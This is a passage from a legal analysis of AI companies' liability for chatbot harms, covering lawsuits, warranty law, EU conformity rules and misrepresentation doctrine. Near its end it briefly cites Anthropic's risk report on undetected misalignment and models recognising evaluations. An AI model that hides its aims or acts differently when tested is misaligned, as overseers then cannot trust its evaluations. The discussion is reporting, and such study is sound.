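Her distinction makes the chest-pain user's claim harder, because the injury came from the words of an answer. The claim would be safer if it concerned the missing emergency filter or the lack of a warning, which are features of the software. The company would reply that the complaint is still about bad advice. Courts will have to decide how far a claimant can recast a complaint about words as one about design, and the distinction may soon become hard to maintain for a product whose main function is to produce words.

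The company could also argue that it provides a service. In *Feldman*, the New Jersey Supreme Court reviewed earlier decisions that exempted doctors and dentists from strict liability because patients pay for their professional skill. One involved a dentist whose needle broke in a patient's jaw. The exemption did not cover a beauty salon whose permanent wave gave a customer dermatitis, or drug companies, which mass-produce goods for profit. A medical chatbot offers something like a doctor's judgement, but its maker sells the same software to everyone, so the company looks more like a drug manufacturer.

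Some claimants may be weakening their own argument that ChatGPT is a product. Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. So do the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The accusation may impress a jury, but practising medicine is a service. A claimant who fails to establish that ChatGPT is a product can still sue for negligence, but would have to show that OpenAI was careless.

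California may produce the next important rulings. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four private lawsuits that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, mainly over its statements about safety. Tech Justice Law had already helped to file a dozen lawsuits. California's courts have combined many of these earlier cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, so that one judge can manage them together, and the group expects the four new ones to join.

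In one of the private lawsuits, Tech Justice Law (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligence resulting in the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Two other clients allege harm to their mental health. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### What OpenAI says it could not have known

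In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. A survivor later sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In a related case, OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

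OpenAI's argument sounds like the asbestos companies' state-of-the-art argument, but they said that scientists did not know their product was dangerous, while OpenAI says that it did not know what one customer intended. A company can foresee that some customers will ask for help with violence without knowing any customer's plans, just as the ladder company can foresee falls. For a design claim, the more useful questions are whether OpenAI could have foreseen that kind of misuse and whether a reasonable change to ChatGPT would have reduced the danger.

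OpenAI has stronger arguments on other points. The gunman chose to commit the crime, and courts are often unwilling to blame a product's maker for what a criminal does with it. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment. A victim's widow told a federal court in October that free speech does not protect the company from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

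OpenAI made a similar argument on 7 December 2026 about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company denied having the special duty psychotherapists have to warn the police or a possible victim when a patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty is separate from a manufacturer's duty to tell users about dangers in its product, so a ruling for OpenAI on this point would not decide whether the company owed the chest-pain user a warning.

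OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and had recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support its claim that the safeguards often worked, but they may also help the victims' lawyers, who can argue that software able to recognise so many troubling requests could have alerted a human reviewer. A few days earlier, a federal judge had refused to keep the attacker's conversations fully sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, so both sides can argue publicly about what the software detected.

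## Express and implied warranties

An American manufacturer that could not have known about a danger usually has a good defence to a claim that it failed to warn, but a much weaker one if it promised that the danger did not exist. The leading case is about a car windscreen.

### The shatterproof windscreen

In May 1930 Sam Baxter bought a Model A Ford from a dealer in Washington State. Ford's catalogues described the windscreen as shatterproof, "so made that it will not fly or shatter under the hardest impact". That October, as Baxter drove through Snoqualmie Pass, a pebble from a passing car hit the windscreen. Small pieces of glass flew into his left eye, and he lost it.

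The trial judge kept the catalogues out of evidence and dismissed the case. Ford argued that it could not have given Baxter a warranty because he had bought the car from the dealer and had no contract with Ford. On 20 June 1932, Judge Herman rejected that argument for the Washington Supreme Court in *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co*. An ordinary buyer cannot tell shatterproof glass from the usual kind by looking, so Baxter was in the same position as a patient who takes a wrongly labelled drug. Manufacturers were using radio, billboards and printed matter to create demand for their goods. Herman thought it would be unjust to let them do this with false claims and then escape liability because the customer had bought from somebody else.

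At the second trial, in June 1933, Ford offered an expert who would have testified that nobody made a better windscreen. The judge excluded the testimony, and the jury found for Baxter. Ford appealed and lost. Judge Holcomb (1934), in *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co*, wrote that the existence of better glass was "wholly immaterial" because Ford had a duty to know that its statements were true: "Otherwise, it should not have made them." It did not matter whether Ford had honestly believed its statements.

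Ford lost because the glass did not match the catalogue. Under this rule, it could have sold the same windscreen without liability if it had claimed only what the glass could do. Likewise, an AI company cannot excuse a false promise by proving that no competitor has a safer model, or that nobody can explain how such models work.

Holcomb's rule covers only facts "susceptible of knowledge", meaning facts that somebody could find out. Ford, for example, could have tested its windscreens by throwing stones at them. A developer might argue that nobody can know whether a model will ever give dangerous advice, so any statement about it is an opinion. This argument seems weak if the company presented its claim as a fact, because buyers will assume it had grounds for the claim. The modern warranty statute also contains no such limit.

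Baxter's case does not help a buyer who cannot point to a false statement. In *Murphy v. Plymouth Motor Corporation* (1940), an injured motorist relied on Baxter's case in the same court, but the judges found no evidence that Plymouth's advertising contained a false statement of fact.

### Fact, goods and bargain

Every American state except Louisiana uses the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. The wording in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-313* is typical. A seller gives an express warranty by making an "affirmation of fact or promise" to the buyer that relates to the goods and becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". A description or sample of the goods can also create one.

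A seller can give a warranty without intending to or using the word "guarantee". But a statement that is merely the seller's "opinion or commendation of the goods" creates no warranty (subsection 2, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*).

"This kettle switches itself off when it boils dry" states a fact about the goods that anyone can test, whereas "We care deeply about your safety" describes the company. A customer would have little basis for returning a working kettle on learning that the company did not care.

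According to the code's official comments, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a buyer does not have to show reliance on a particular statement for it to be part of the "basis of the bargain". The seller's statements about the goods while making the deal are normally included, and the seller needs "clear affirmative proof" to exclude one. The buyer still needs some connection with the statement. In one Hawaii case, advertisements created no warranty because there was no evidence that the buyer had received them as part of the deal or even knew about them. Someone who reads "safe" on the sign-up page of an AI medical assistant therefore has a much better claim than someone who finds the word in a company blog post after the accident.

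A statement made after the sale can also be a warranty, as a change to the contract. The comments give the example of a buyer who asks for an extra assurance when taking delivery. Similarly, if a hospital asks its supplier whether a new version of the assistant is still safe, an email saying that it is may create a warranty.

### Innocent claims that injure people

A separate rule covers injured people who have no contract with the seller. Section 402B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies to anyone in the business of selling goods who publicly misstates an important fact about the goods' character or quality. If a consumer justifiably relies on the statement and suffers physical harm, the seller is liable even if it was neither dishonest nor careless. The Restatement's first illustration is based on Baxter's windscreen. Not every state has adopted section 402B, and it does not cover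 purely financial losses.

The Supreme Court of Texas applied the rule to a danger the seller could not have foreseen. After Glenn Crocker suffered frostbite in two fingers in July 1967, his doctors prescribed a new painkiller, Talwin. A representative of its maker, Winthrop Laboratories, had told one of the doctors that the drug was as harmless as aspirin and could not cause addiction. Crocker became addicted. In June 1968, after detoxification had lowered his tolerance, he left the hospital, received an injection of another drug at home and died.

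In *Crocker v. Winthrop Lab., Div. of Sterling Drug, Inc*, the jury found that Winthrop could not reasonably have foreseen, given the medical knowledge of the day, that its drug Talwin would cause addiction in an appreciable number of people. Justice Reavley (1974) would not hold the company liable merely for failing to warn of a danger that became known later. But the company had "positively and specifically" represented the drug as free from any danger of addiction, and it was liable for that claim "[w]hatever the danger and state of medical knowledge". Crocker did not have to rely on the claim himself, because his doctor had relied on it.

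Winthrop would probably have won if its representative had said that the trials had found no addiction so far. The company had tested the drug extensively, and federal regulators had approved it, but it made the mistake of turning the results into a promise about every future patient. An AI company makes the same mistake if it announces that its product is safe because the product passed a set of tests.

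### Puffery and the three statements

Puffery is sales talk too vague for a reasonable buyer to treat as a statement of fact. Courts have found it puffery to call a jukebox a "good machine", to say a mobile home would "last a lifetime" and to call a fingernail kit "wonderful".

The California Supreme Court, however, has treated the word "safe" as more than puffery. In 1966 Louise Hauter bought her teenage son Fred a Golfing Gizmo, a golf ball on a long cord that sprang back after each shot. The box said "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player". The following July the cord caught on Fred's club, and the ball hit him on the head and caused brain damage. A jury unanimously found for the sellers, but the trial judge overrode the verdict. In *Hauter v. Zogarts*, Justice Tobriner (1975) agreed for the court that the evidence could support only a verdict for the Hauters. The words on the box stated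 a fact about the product, whereas the catalogue's claim that a few hours' practice would have the customer "challenging Jack Nicklaus" looked like puffery.

The sellers argued that they had meant the Gizmo was safe when the player hit the ball squarely. Tobriner replied that they had designed it for beginners, who rarely hit it squarely, and that the test was what a buyer reasonably believed. Scholars disagreed about whether the code had removed the need to prove reliance or had only shifted the burden of proof to the seller. The court did not settle the question, because Fred had read the words and believed them.

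The fictional company's statement A, "Our assistant is safe", is close to these words. The company would point out that it did not write "completely", and that "safe" could refer to many things in a chatbot, including privacy and bad language, whereas the Gizmo's box named the accident that would not happen. But Tobriner listed earlier cases in which courts had treated the word "safe" alone as a statement of fact about products such as a cosmetic and a home permanent-wave kit. A buyer of a medical assistant would reasonably take the word to mean at least that the assistant would not tell someone with a medical emergency to stay at home. The company might then argue that the assistant was safe for people who described their symptoms clearly. This argument should fail for the same reason as the squarely-hit-ball argument, because the product's expected users include frightened people who describe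 their symptoms badly.

Statement B, "Reviewers found no dangerous advice in 3,000 representative test conversations", is also a statement of fact about the product, so it can be an express warranty, but a much weaker one. If the company ran the tests as described, the bad answer about chest pain does not breach it, because finding no failures in 3,000 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.1%.

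The word "representative" could still cause trouble for the company. Suppose a hospital buys the assistant, and its doctors find dangerous advice in 100 of the first 10,000 real conversations. At that 1% rate, 3,000 clean test conversations would be almost impossible, so a jury could fairly conclude that the test questions were unlike real ones or that the reviewers missed dangerous answers. If the company also showed the hospital some of the conversations, the rule about samples might apply. Under the official comments, a seller who exhibits a sample as taken from existing stock must have drawn it fairly, and a court would ask whether the seller meant it to represent the whole or only to suggest what the whole was like. A salesperson who shows the twenty best conversations and calls them typical risks a warranty claim.

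Statement C, "We believe the risk of serious harm is low", will usually fall under the exception for opinions because it states a belief and "low" has no agreed meaning. Under the comments, however, an opinion can become part of the bargain, and a hospital that asked for the company's expert judgement before signing could argue that this one did. The company would also lose most of the protection if it replaced "low" with a number, because "Fewer than one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations" is a promise that the hospital can check against its own records. If the company never held the belief, the hospital's remedy is a claim for misrepresentation.

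### Promises that the law adds

A buyer may have a warranty even if the seller promised nothing. Under section 2-314 of the code, a merchant who sells goods of a particular kind implicitly promises that they are merchantable. Among other things, the goods must be fit for their ordinary uses and match any promises on the container or label, and the Golfing Gizmo met neither requirement.

Section 2-315 adds a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose if the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose suitable goods. Suppose a clinic tells the company that it wants software to decide which night-time callers need an ambulance, and the company recommends its assistant. If the assistant is unfit for that task, the company could breach this second warranty even though the assistant is good at explaining prescriptions, its ordinary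 purpose.

Merchantable goods do not have to be perfect, and nobody has settled how often a chatbot can be wrong and still be merchantable. Courts have also disagreed about whether a seller breaches an implied warranty when its product has a danger that nobody could have known about.

Edwin Green smoked the American Tobacco Company's cigarettes from the mid-1920s until 1956 and died of lung cancer in 1958. A jury found that the cigarettes had caused the cancer, but also that the company could not have known of the danger by "reasonable application of human skill and foresight". A federal appeals court asked the Supreme Court of Florida whether that ignorance was a defence. In *Green v. American Tobacco Company*, Justice Drew (1963) answered that it was not, because what the maker knew, or could have known, was "wholly irrelevant" to an implied warranty. Drew relied on an earlier case in which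 a shopkeeper was liable for selling a bad tin of sardines, even though the shopkeeper could not have discovered the problem without opening the tin and making it unsaleable. Drew saw no reasonable distinction between a seller who cannot look inside a tin and one whose product is dangerous in a way that science has not yet discovered.

The opinion left open whether the cigarettes were unmerchantable. At a new trial the jury found for the company, and the federal appeals court let that verdict stand in 1969. Although the company could not plead ignorance, Green's family failed to convince the jury that cigarettes as a whole were unfit for use. A developer facing the same rule would similarly argue that an assistant which answers millions of questions well is fit for its ordinary purpose despite some terrible answers.

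The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998), took the opposite view of unknowable dangers, at least for missing warnings. Florence Vassallo had received silicone breast implants in 1977, and one later ruptured. Until then, Massachusetts courts had presumed in implied warranty cases that a manufacturer knew every risk of its product. The court abandoned that presumption because it believed the law should encourage conduct "that is capable of being performed". A manufacturer is now liable under this warranty for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale or reasonable testing would have revealed it. As in New Jersey, courts expect the manufacturer to know what an expert would know, and its duty to warn continues after the sale.

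The change made no difference to Vassallo, who won because the implants' maker had been negligent. The maker had received 129 complaints of ruptured implants in 1976 alone. The silicone gel had failed a 90-day toxicity test, and nothing in the record indicated that the company had repeated it. The new rule would probably not protect an AI developer with a similar history of complaints and a failed test it never followed up.

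Green's case was about whether a product was fit to sell, and Vassallo's was about whether it needed a warning, so the two decisions conflict less than they seem to. A company that could not have discovered the chest-pain fault would have a good defense in Massachusetts against a claim that it failed to warn. The user might instead challenge the design. Under model jury instructions that the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2025) published on 26 September 2025, a manufacturer breaches the implied warranty if its "conscious design choices" made the product unreasonably dangerous. No engineer consciously chose to have the model misread one unusual phrase, so the user would do better to attack the deliberate decision to release the assistant without a separate check for emergencies.

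Much the same arguments for each view divided judges in the asbestos cases. In either state, an express promise that the product was free of the danger would make it largely unnecessary to argue about knowledge.

### Software that stays on the company's servers

The code's sales rules apply to goods, which are movable things. Courts have often treated software on a disk as goods, and sometimes downloaded software too. They have been more reluctant to do so when the software runs on the seller's servers, as most AI assistants do, because the customer pays for access and never receives a copy. The word "chattel" in section 402B raises the same problem.

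According to the official comments, the drafters did not mean to stop courts from recognising warranties outside sales, such as when goods are hired out. A judge could therefore apply the same principles to a hosted assistant by analogy, but is not obliged to.

This uncertainty affects express promises least. If a hospital's contract states that the assistant will direct every caller with chest pain to emergency services, the hospital can sue for breach of contract if it fails to, whether the assistant is goods, a service or something else. The classification matters more for implied warranties, because under ordinary contract law a service provider usually promises only reasonable care. A user of hosted software may therefore have to prove carelessness.

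A company that sells a physical device with the assistant built in is in a different position. In 2022 the code's sponsors proposed rules for transactions that combine goods with services or software licences, and many states have adopted them. The sales rules generally apply to the whole deal if the goods are the main part of it, and mainly to the goods otherwise. The buyer of a bedside monitor that also gives medical advice may therefore have an implied warranty that a subscriber to the same advice on a website lacks.

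### Safety claims and "as is" terms

Developers try to remove warranties in their terms of service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force for American consumers since 1 January 2026, provide ChatGPT "as is". In capital letters, the company disclaims all warranties, "express, implied, statutory or otherwise", including those of merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose. Users agree to rely on the answers at their sole risk and not to treat them as a substitute for professional advice. The terms also limit OpenAI's total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months. Yet in its *Usage Policies*, OpenAI claims that it builds products "that maximize helpfulness and freedom, while ensuring safety".

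Anthropic has a similar pair of statements. Its researchers write that they "test to ensure our models remain honest and harmless". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, which took effect on 8 October 2025, cover Claude.ai and its paid version, Claude Pro. According to ConductAtlas' *Services Provided As-Is Without Warranty*, a July 2026 record in an archive of companies' terms, Anthropic disclaims all warranties on its services, its models' outputs and their "actions". Including "actions" matters because an assistant may be able to send emails or buy things for the user.

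Section 2-316 of the code makes implied warranties fairly easy to exclude. A written clause that excludes the warranty of merchantability must mention merchantability and be conspicuous, and a phrase such as "as is" normally excludes all implied warranties by itself. If the code applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI's disclaimer in capital letters probably excludes them. Some states restrict these exclusions in consumer sales. The code also presumes that a limit on compensation for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair, so OpenAI could not rely on its $100 limit in a case like the chest-pain accident.

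Express warranties are much harder to disclaim. Under the same section, a court tries to read the promise and the disclaimer as consistent, and if it cannot reasonably do so, the disclaimer has no effect. According to the official comments, a clause disclaiming "all warranties, express or implied" cannot cancel the seller's description of the product. A company that advertises "This assistant always tells users with chest pain to call 911" can't cancel that promise with a general disclaimer in its terms. In the Gizmo case, the sellers had no written disclaimer and relied on a drawing of a golfer hitting the ball correctly. Tobriner held that only clear words, fairly brought to the buyer's attention and freely accepted, could have shifted the risk to the buyer.

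Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's general claim is as specific as the 911 promise. OpenAI's phrase "while ensuring safety" is worded more strongly, since it describes the products and doesn't mention testing. But it comes from a document mainly about how customers should behave, and OpenAI would call it a statement of its aims. Anthropic's sentence describes why its researchers run tests. An injured user could argue that either sentence created a warranty, relying mainly on the case about the Gizmo's box, but a precise claim from the product's sales page would probably be easier to use.

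An entire-agreement clause is a better way for a company to keep a promise from binding it. The order form used by Baxter's dealer stated that it contained the entire contract and that the dealer gave no warranty, so the judges refused to hear evidence of what the dealer's salesman had said. Ford could not rely on the form because it was not a party to the contract. OpenAI contracts directly with its users, and its American terms contain an entire-agreement clause. If a court accepts those terms as the complete and final agreement, it may disregard safety promises from an advertisement or a sales call when deciding what the contract contains. That rule generally doesn't block claims for misrepresentation, and it should not block a claim under section 402B, because neither depends on the contract. Still, a hospital that cares about a particular safety promise should have the company write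 it into the contract.

### Conformity in the European Union

European consumers have stronger rights against such clauses under two directives adopted in 2019, which have applied since 1 January 2022. Directive 2019/770 covers digital content and digital services, including hosted software, so the American argument over whether software counts as goods does not arise. Directive 2019/771 covers physical goods, including those that need software to work, such as a smartwatch with a built-in assistant.

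The first directive can cover a free chatbot if the company uses the customer's personal data for more than running the service and obeying the law. The directive excludes healthcare provided by professionals, but according to its recitals it does cover health apps that people can obtain without going through a professional, so the fictional assistant would qualify.

The seller must supply something that conforms both to the contract and to an objective standard. Under Article 8 of Directive 2019/770, a digital service must be fit for the purposes people normally use such services for, and must have the qualities that are normal for services of its type and that a consumer may reasonably expect. Public statements by the seller or by businesses earlier in the supply chain, particularly in advertising, count towards those expectations. If the fictional company built its assistant on another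 developer's model, that developer's safety claims could raise the standard the company must meet.

A seller is not bound by a public statement if it proves that it did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known, that the statement had been corrected in a comparable way before the customer signed up, or that the statement could not have influenced the customer's decision. To rely on a correction, a company that put "safe" on billboards would need one about as prominent, and a footnote on its website would presumably not be enough. Article 7 of Directive 2019/771 has much the same rules for goods.

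A seller can also depart from the objective standard by specifically telling the consumer, when they make the contract, that a particular characteristic falls short of it, but the consumer must expressly and separately accept this. A general "as is" clause is not enough. A box marked "I understand that this assistant may fail to recognise a heart attack" might be specific enough, but "AI can make mistakes" probably isn't. Any other contract term that takes away the consumer's rights under the directives does not bind the consumer.

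The seller also cannot defend itself by arguing that nobody knew about the fault or how to avoid it. While a subscription is running, the seller bears the burden of proving that the service conformed. If a repair is impossible, the seller does not have to attempt it, but the consumer may then pay less or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract. Under these European rules, Ford could have used its expert to explain why it was not replacing the glass, but it would still have had to refund part of the price.

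However, the test of what is normal helps developers. If every assistant of the same type occasionally gives a bad answer, one bad answer may not prove a lack of conformity unless the company's own statements led people to expect better. The directives also leave compensation for injuries to national law, so the chest-pain user would get a refund under these rules and would seek compensation for the injury under product liability law.

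OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain no "as is" clause for consumers. The company commits to "reasonable skill and care" and acknowledges that consumers in the European Economic Area have a legal guarantee covering its services. The $100 limit appears only in an addendum for business users. The European terms also expressly make the Usage Policies part of the contract, so a European consumer could argue that "while ensuring safety" is a contractual term as well as a public statement.

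A hospital in Paris or Berlin could not use these consumer rights, because the directives protect only individuals acting outside their trade or profession. Unless national law gives the hospital similar rights, it must rely on what it persuaded the company to put in writing, as an American hospital does.

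## Misrepresentation and overstated confidence

A seller who breaks a warranty is liable even if it sincerely believed its promise. In a fraud case, the seller's beliefs can decide the outcome, so a court will examine what people in the company thought and knew when they made the statement.

### Honest belief and the Plymouth trams

In February 1883 the directors of a new tramway company in Plymouth published a prospectus inviting the public to buy shares. They wrote that the company had the right to run its trams by steam instead of horses, which would save money. But the company could use steam only if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented. The directors assumed consent was a formality. Sir Henry Peek bought shares relying on the prospectus. The Board then refused consent for most of the line, and the company collapsed.

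Peek sued the directors for fraud and lost. In *Derry v Peek*, decided on 1 July 1889, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. The directors had been careless, but they had honestly believed what they wrote.

*Derry v Peek* does not protect everyone who claims to have been sincere. Lord Herschell, who gave the main speech, said that if a speaker had no reasonable grounds for a belief, a court may infer that the speaker never held it. He also said that people who shut their eyes to the facts, or deliberately avoid looking into them, have no honest belief. A developer that cancelled a safety test because it feared the result would have little protection under the ruling.

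Parliament evidently thought the rule too lenient towards people raising money from the public. In 1890 it made directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds for believing them.

### Claiming too much confidence

Many American courts use a broader test for scienter, the state of mind that fraud requires, from section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. A person who makes a misrepresentation meets this test if they know or believe that it is untrue, have less confidence in it than they state or imply, or know that they lack the basis for it that they state or imply.

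Suppose a surveyor tells a house buyer, "I have inspected the roof, and I am certain it is sound." The surveyor has never been on the roof, but thinks it is probably sound because the same builder did good work next door. If the roof leaks, the surveyor's honest belief is no defence, because the surveyor claimed an inspection they never made and a certainty they did not feel. An English judge could reach much the same result by treating "I have inspected the roof" as a separate statement that the surveyor knew was false. But the American test also clearly covers a surveyor who only implies an inspection.

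In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent. Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court held that accountants who certify that they know something is true, when they don't know it, cannot defend themselves by saying they believed it. The court ordered a new trial of the fraud claim.

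The tests of confidence and basis matter most for opaque systems because a developer will seldom know that a broad safety claim is false. Before the chest-pain accident, nobody at the fictional medical-advice company knew that its assistant would tell this user to wait. But employees knew which tests they had run, what they had found and roughly how confident they were. A court can compare the public claim with test records, emails and the minutes of the launch meeting without needing anyone to explain the model.

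A developer's safety claims are not fraudulent merely because it admits that it cannot explain its model. Trials can justify confidence in a product that nobody can fully explain, as they did for the seizure drug levetiracetam. The admission becomes damaging when the developer implies knowledge that tests cannot supply. For example, a company that says it has "eliminated" dangerous medical advice implies that it knows how the model will respond to questions nobody has asked. Its own engineers would probably testify that they don't know this.

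In a large company, the person who writes a safety claim may not know the evidence. If a marketing manager sincerely writes "safe" while an engineer has a file of dangerous answers, American courts disagree about whether a court can combine what the two employees knew. Many look for at least one person who was responsible for the statement and had the state of mind that fraud requires. The company may therefore escape a fraud claim because its staff did not talk to each other, but that failure would be good evidence of negligence.

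### Careless claims, reliance and loss

Under section 552 of the same Restatement, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide other people's business dealings may have to pay for their financial losses. An AI company can be careless without lying. Suppose it finds no dangerous advice in 3,000 test conversations and announces a failure rate below one in 100,000. Its managers may believe the figure, but anyone competent in statistics could have told them that the tests do not support it.

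This liability extends only to a limited group of people whom the supplier intends to guide with the information, or knows that someone else will guide with it. In *Ultramares*, Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim because he feared that accountants would face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A hospital that asks the company for its test results before signing a contract is clearly in the group, but a clinic that later finds the same results on a website may not be.

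Section 311 allows broader claims for physical harm. It covers harm caused by careless false information, including harm to third parties whom the speaker should have expected to be put at risk. If a hospital relied on statement B, about the 3,000 conversations, and put the assistant on its website, a patient who followed the dangerous advice might have a claim even without having read the statement.

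Someone must still have relied on the company's statements. If the user with chest pain signed up because a friend recommended the assistant, and nobody else acted on those statements, a misrepresentation lawsuit fails however dishonest they were. The reliance must also be justified. A hospital whose own doctors had already found dangerous answers in a trial could hardly argue that it was justified in trusting the company's brochure. But a victim of fraud does not usually have to investigate a statement that looks plausible, and an outsider would find it hard to investigate a model anyway.

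The amount of compensation can depend on whether the company was dishonest or only careless. Suppose a hospital pays $500,000 for an AI assistant that would have been worth $600,000 if the company's claims had been true but is worth $200,000. Under the Restatement, the hospital can recover $300,000 for negligence, the difference between what it paid and the value it received. For fraud it can recover the benefit of the bargain, which is $400,000, the difference between the value it was promised and the value it received. A company can also be liable for physical harm caused by a false claim it made innocently, under section 402B, the rule that applied to the painkiller Talwin.

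### Half-truths and silence

A company can also mislead people without saying anything false. Under section 529, a true statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows that its omissions make it materially misleading.

The California Supreme Court considered half-truths that led to physical harm in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). Officials at several school districts had written warm references for a teacher, allegedly omitting known complaints of sexual misconduct. Another school hired the teacher, who was accused of molesting a 13-year-old student there. The court allowed her misrepresentation claims to proceed. The officials might have been free to refuse a reference, but once they praised the teacher's conduct with students, they could not leave out facts that made the praise misleading. Although the student had never read the letters, it was enough that the school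 had relied on them.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, decided on 12 April 2024, the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence in federal securities law. A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and a coming international rule would sharply limit the sulphur in ships' fuel. Investors complained that Macquarie had not discussed the rule in its reports, although a regulation required companies to disclose known trends of this kind. The justices held unanimously that pure silence cannot support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the main federal anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, so investors have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor likened silence to a child not telling their parents about eating a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that they had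 dessert.

An AI company that publishes nothing about safety therefore faces less legal risk under this rule than one that publishes only its good results, which may seem an unfortunate incentive. However, customers and investors often ask about safety, and a company that answers has to answer fairly. Silence is also no defence to a product liability claim for failing to warn.

A developer's description of an outside review can easily become a half-truth if it omits the review's limits. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed part of a risk report by Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, that their review was "relatively lightweight" and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.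 It also says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. If a company said only that "independent experts reviewed our risk assessment", many readers would assume that the experts had tested the models themselves.

### What "we believe" implies

When Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, sold shares in 2005, it told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Investors sued, alleging among other things that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that one contract carried a heightened legal risk.

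In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that a company's sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the company may still be liable if it leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, or what it knew, that conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand the opinion to imply. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

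The court also limited the rule. A company does not have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, because reasonable investors know that opinions usually rest on mixed evidence. Kagan thought that a company could stay silent about one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved the practice. Investors must also read an opinion together with the caveats around it. To sue, they must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge, rather than merely assert that it had no good basis for the opinion.

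Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought that this test departed from the common law and would invite "roundabout attacks upon expressions of opinion", according to Vedder Price's *U.S. Supreme Court's Long-Awaited Omnicare Decision*. In Scalia's view, someone who gives an opinion normally implies only that they think their own inquiry was good enough. The objection has some force for AI, because people haven't agreed on how much testing a careful developer does, and jurors might invent a standard after an accident. The objection is much weaker for a developer that did no testing.

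*Omnicare* interprets a securities statute, so it does not bind a state court hearing a patient's claim. But Kagan drew on the common law, and section 539 of the Restatement contains a similar rule for opinions about facts the listener does not know.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a useful example of a company publishing its opinions with the reasons for them. The company judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive form of misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, that nobody has noticed. It gives four arguments for this, two of which it says support only a rating of "somewhat unlikely". It also acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. Readers may find the arguments weak, but they can examine them. Someone alleging fraud would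 have to show that the company's researchers were privately less confident than they said, or that they left out something serious.

### Testing the three statements

The same claim can be honest or fraudulent depending on what the company did before publishing it. The table compares three versions of the fictional company. One found dangerous answers and hid them, another never tested its assistant, and a third tested it and published the tests' limits next to the claim.

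| Statement | Hid bad results | Never tested | Tested and disclosed the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Our assistant is safe" | Fraud | Probably fraud, because "safe" implies that someone checked | Fraud unlikely, negligence possible |
| B: "Reviewers found no dangerous advice in 3,000 representative test conversations" | Half-truth | A plain lie | True, unless "representative" was careless |
| C: "We believe the risk of serious harm is low" | Misleading if the results were serious | Misleading, because the belief implies some inquiry | Not misleading, even if the belief proves wrong |

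The company that never tested may sincerely think its assistant is safe, perhaps because it bought the underlying model from a famous developer. Under *Derry v Peek*, that belief might defeat a fraud claim over statement A. Under section 526 it probably would not, because buyers of a medical product would assume somebody had tested it for dangerous advice, and the company knew nobody had.

Statement B can mislead even if every word is true. Suppose the company ran five separate batches of 3,000 conversations, found dangerous answers in four of them and published the fifth. If the assistant really fails once in 1,000 conversations, a single batch has about a 5% chance of coming out clean. The chance that at least one of five will be clean is

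1 − (1 − 0.05)^5 ≈ 0.23

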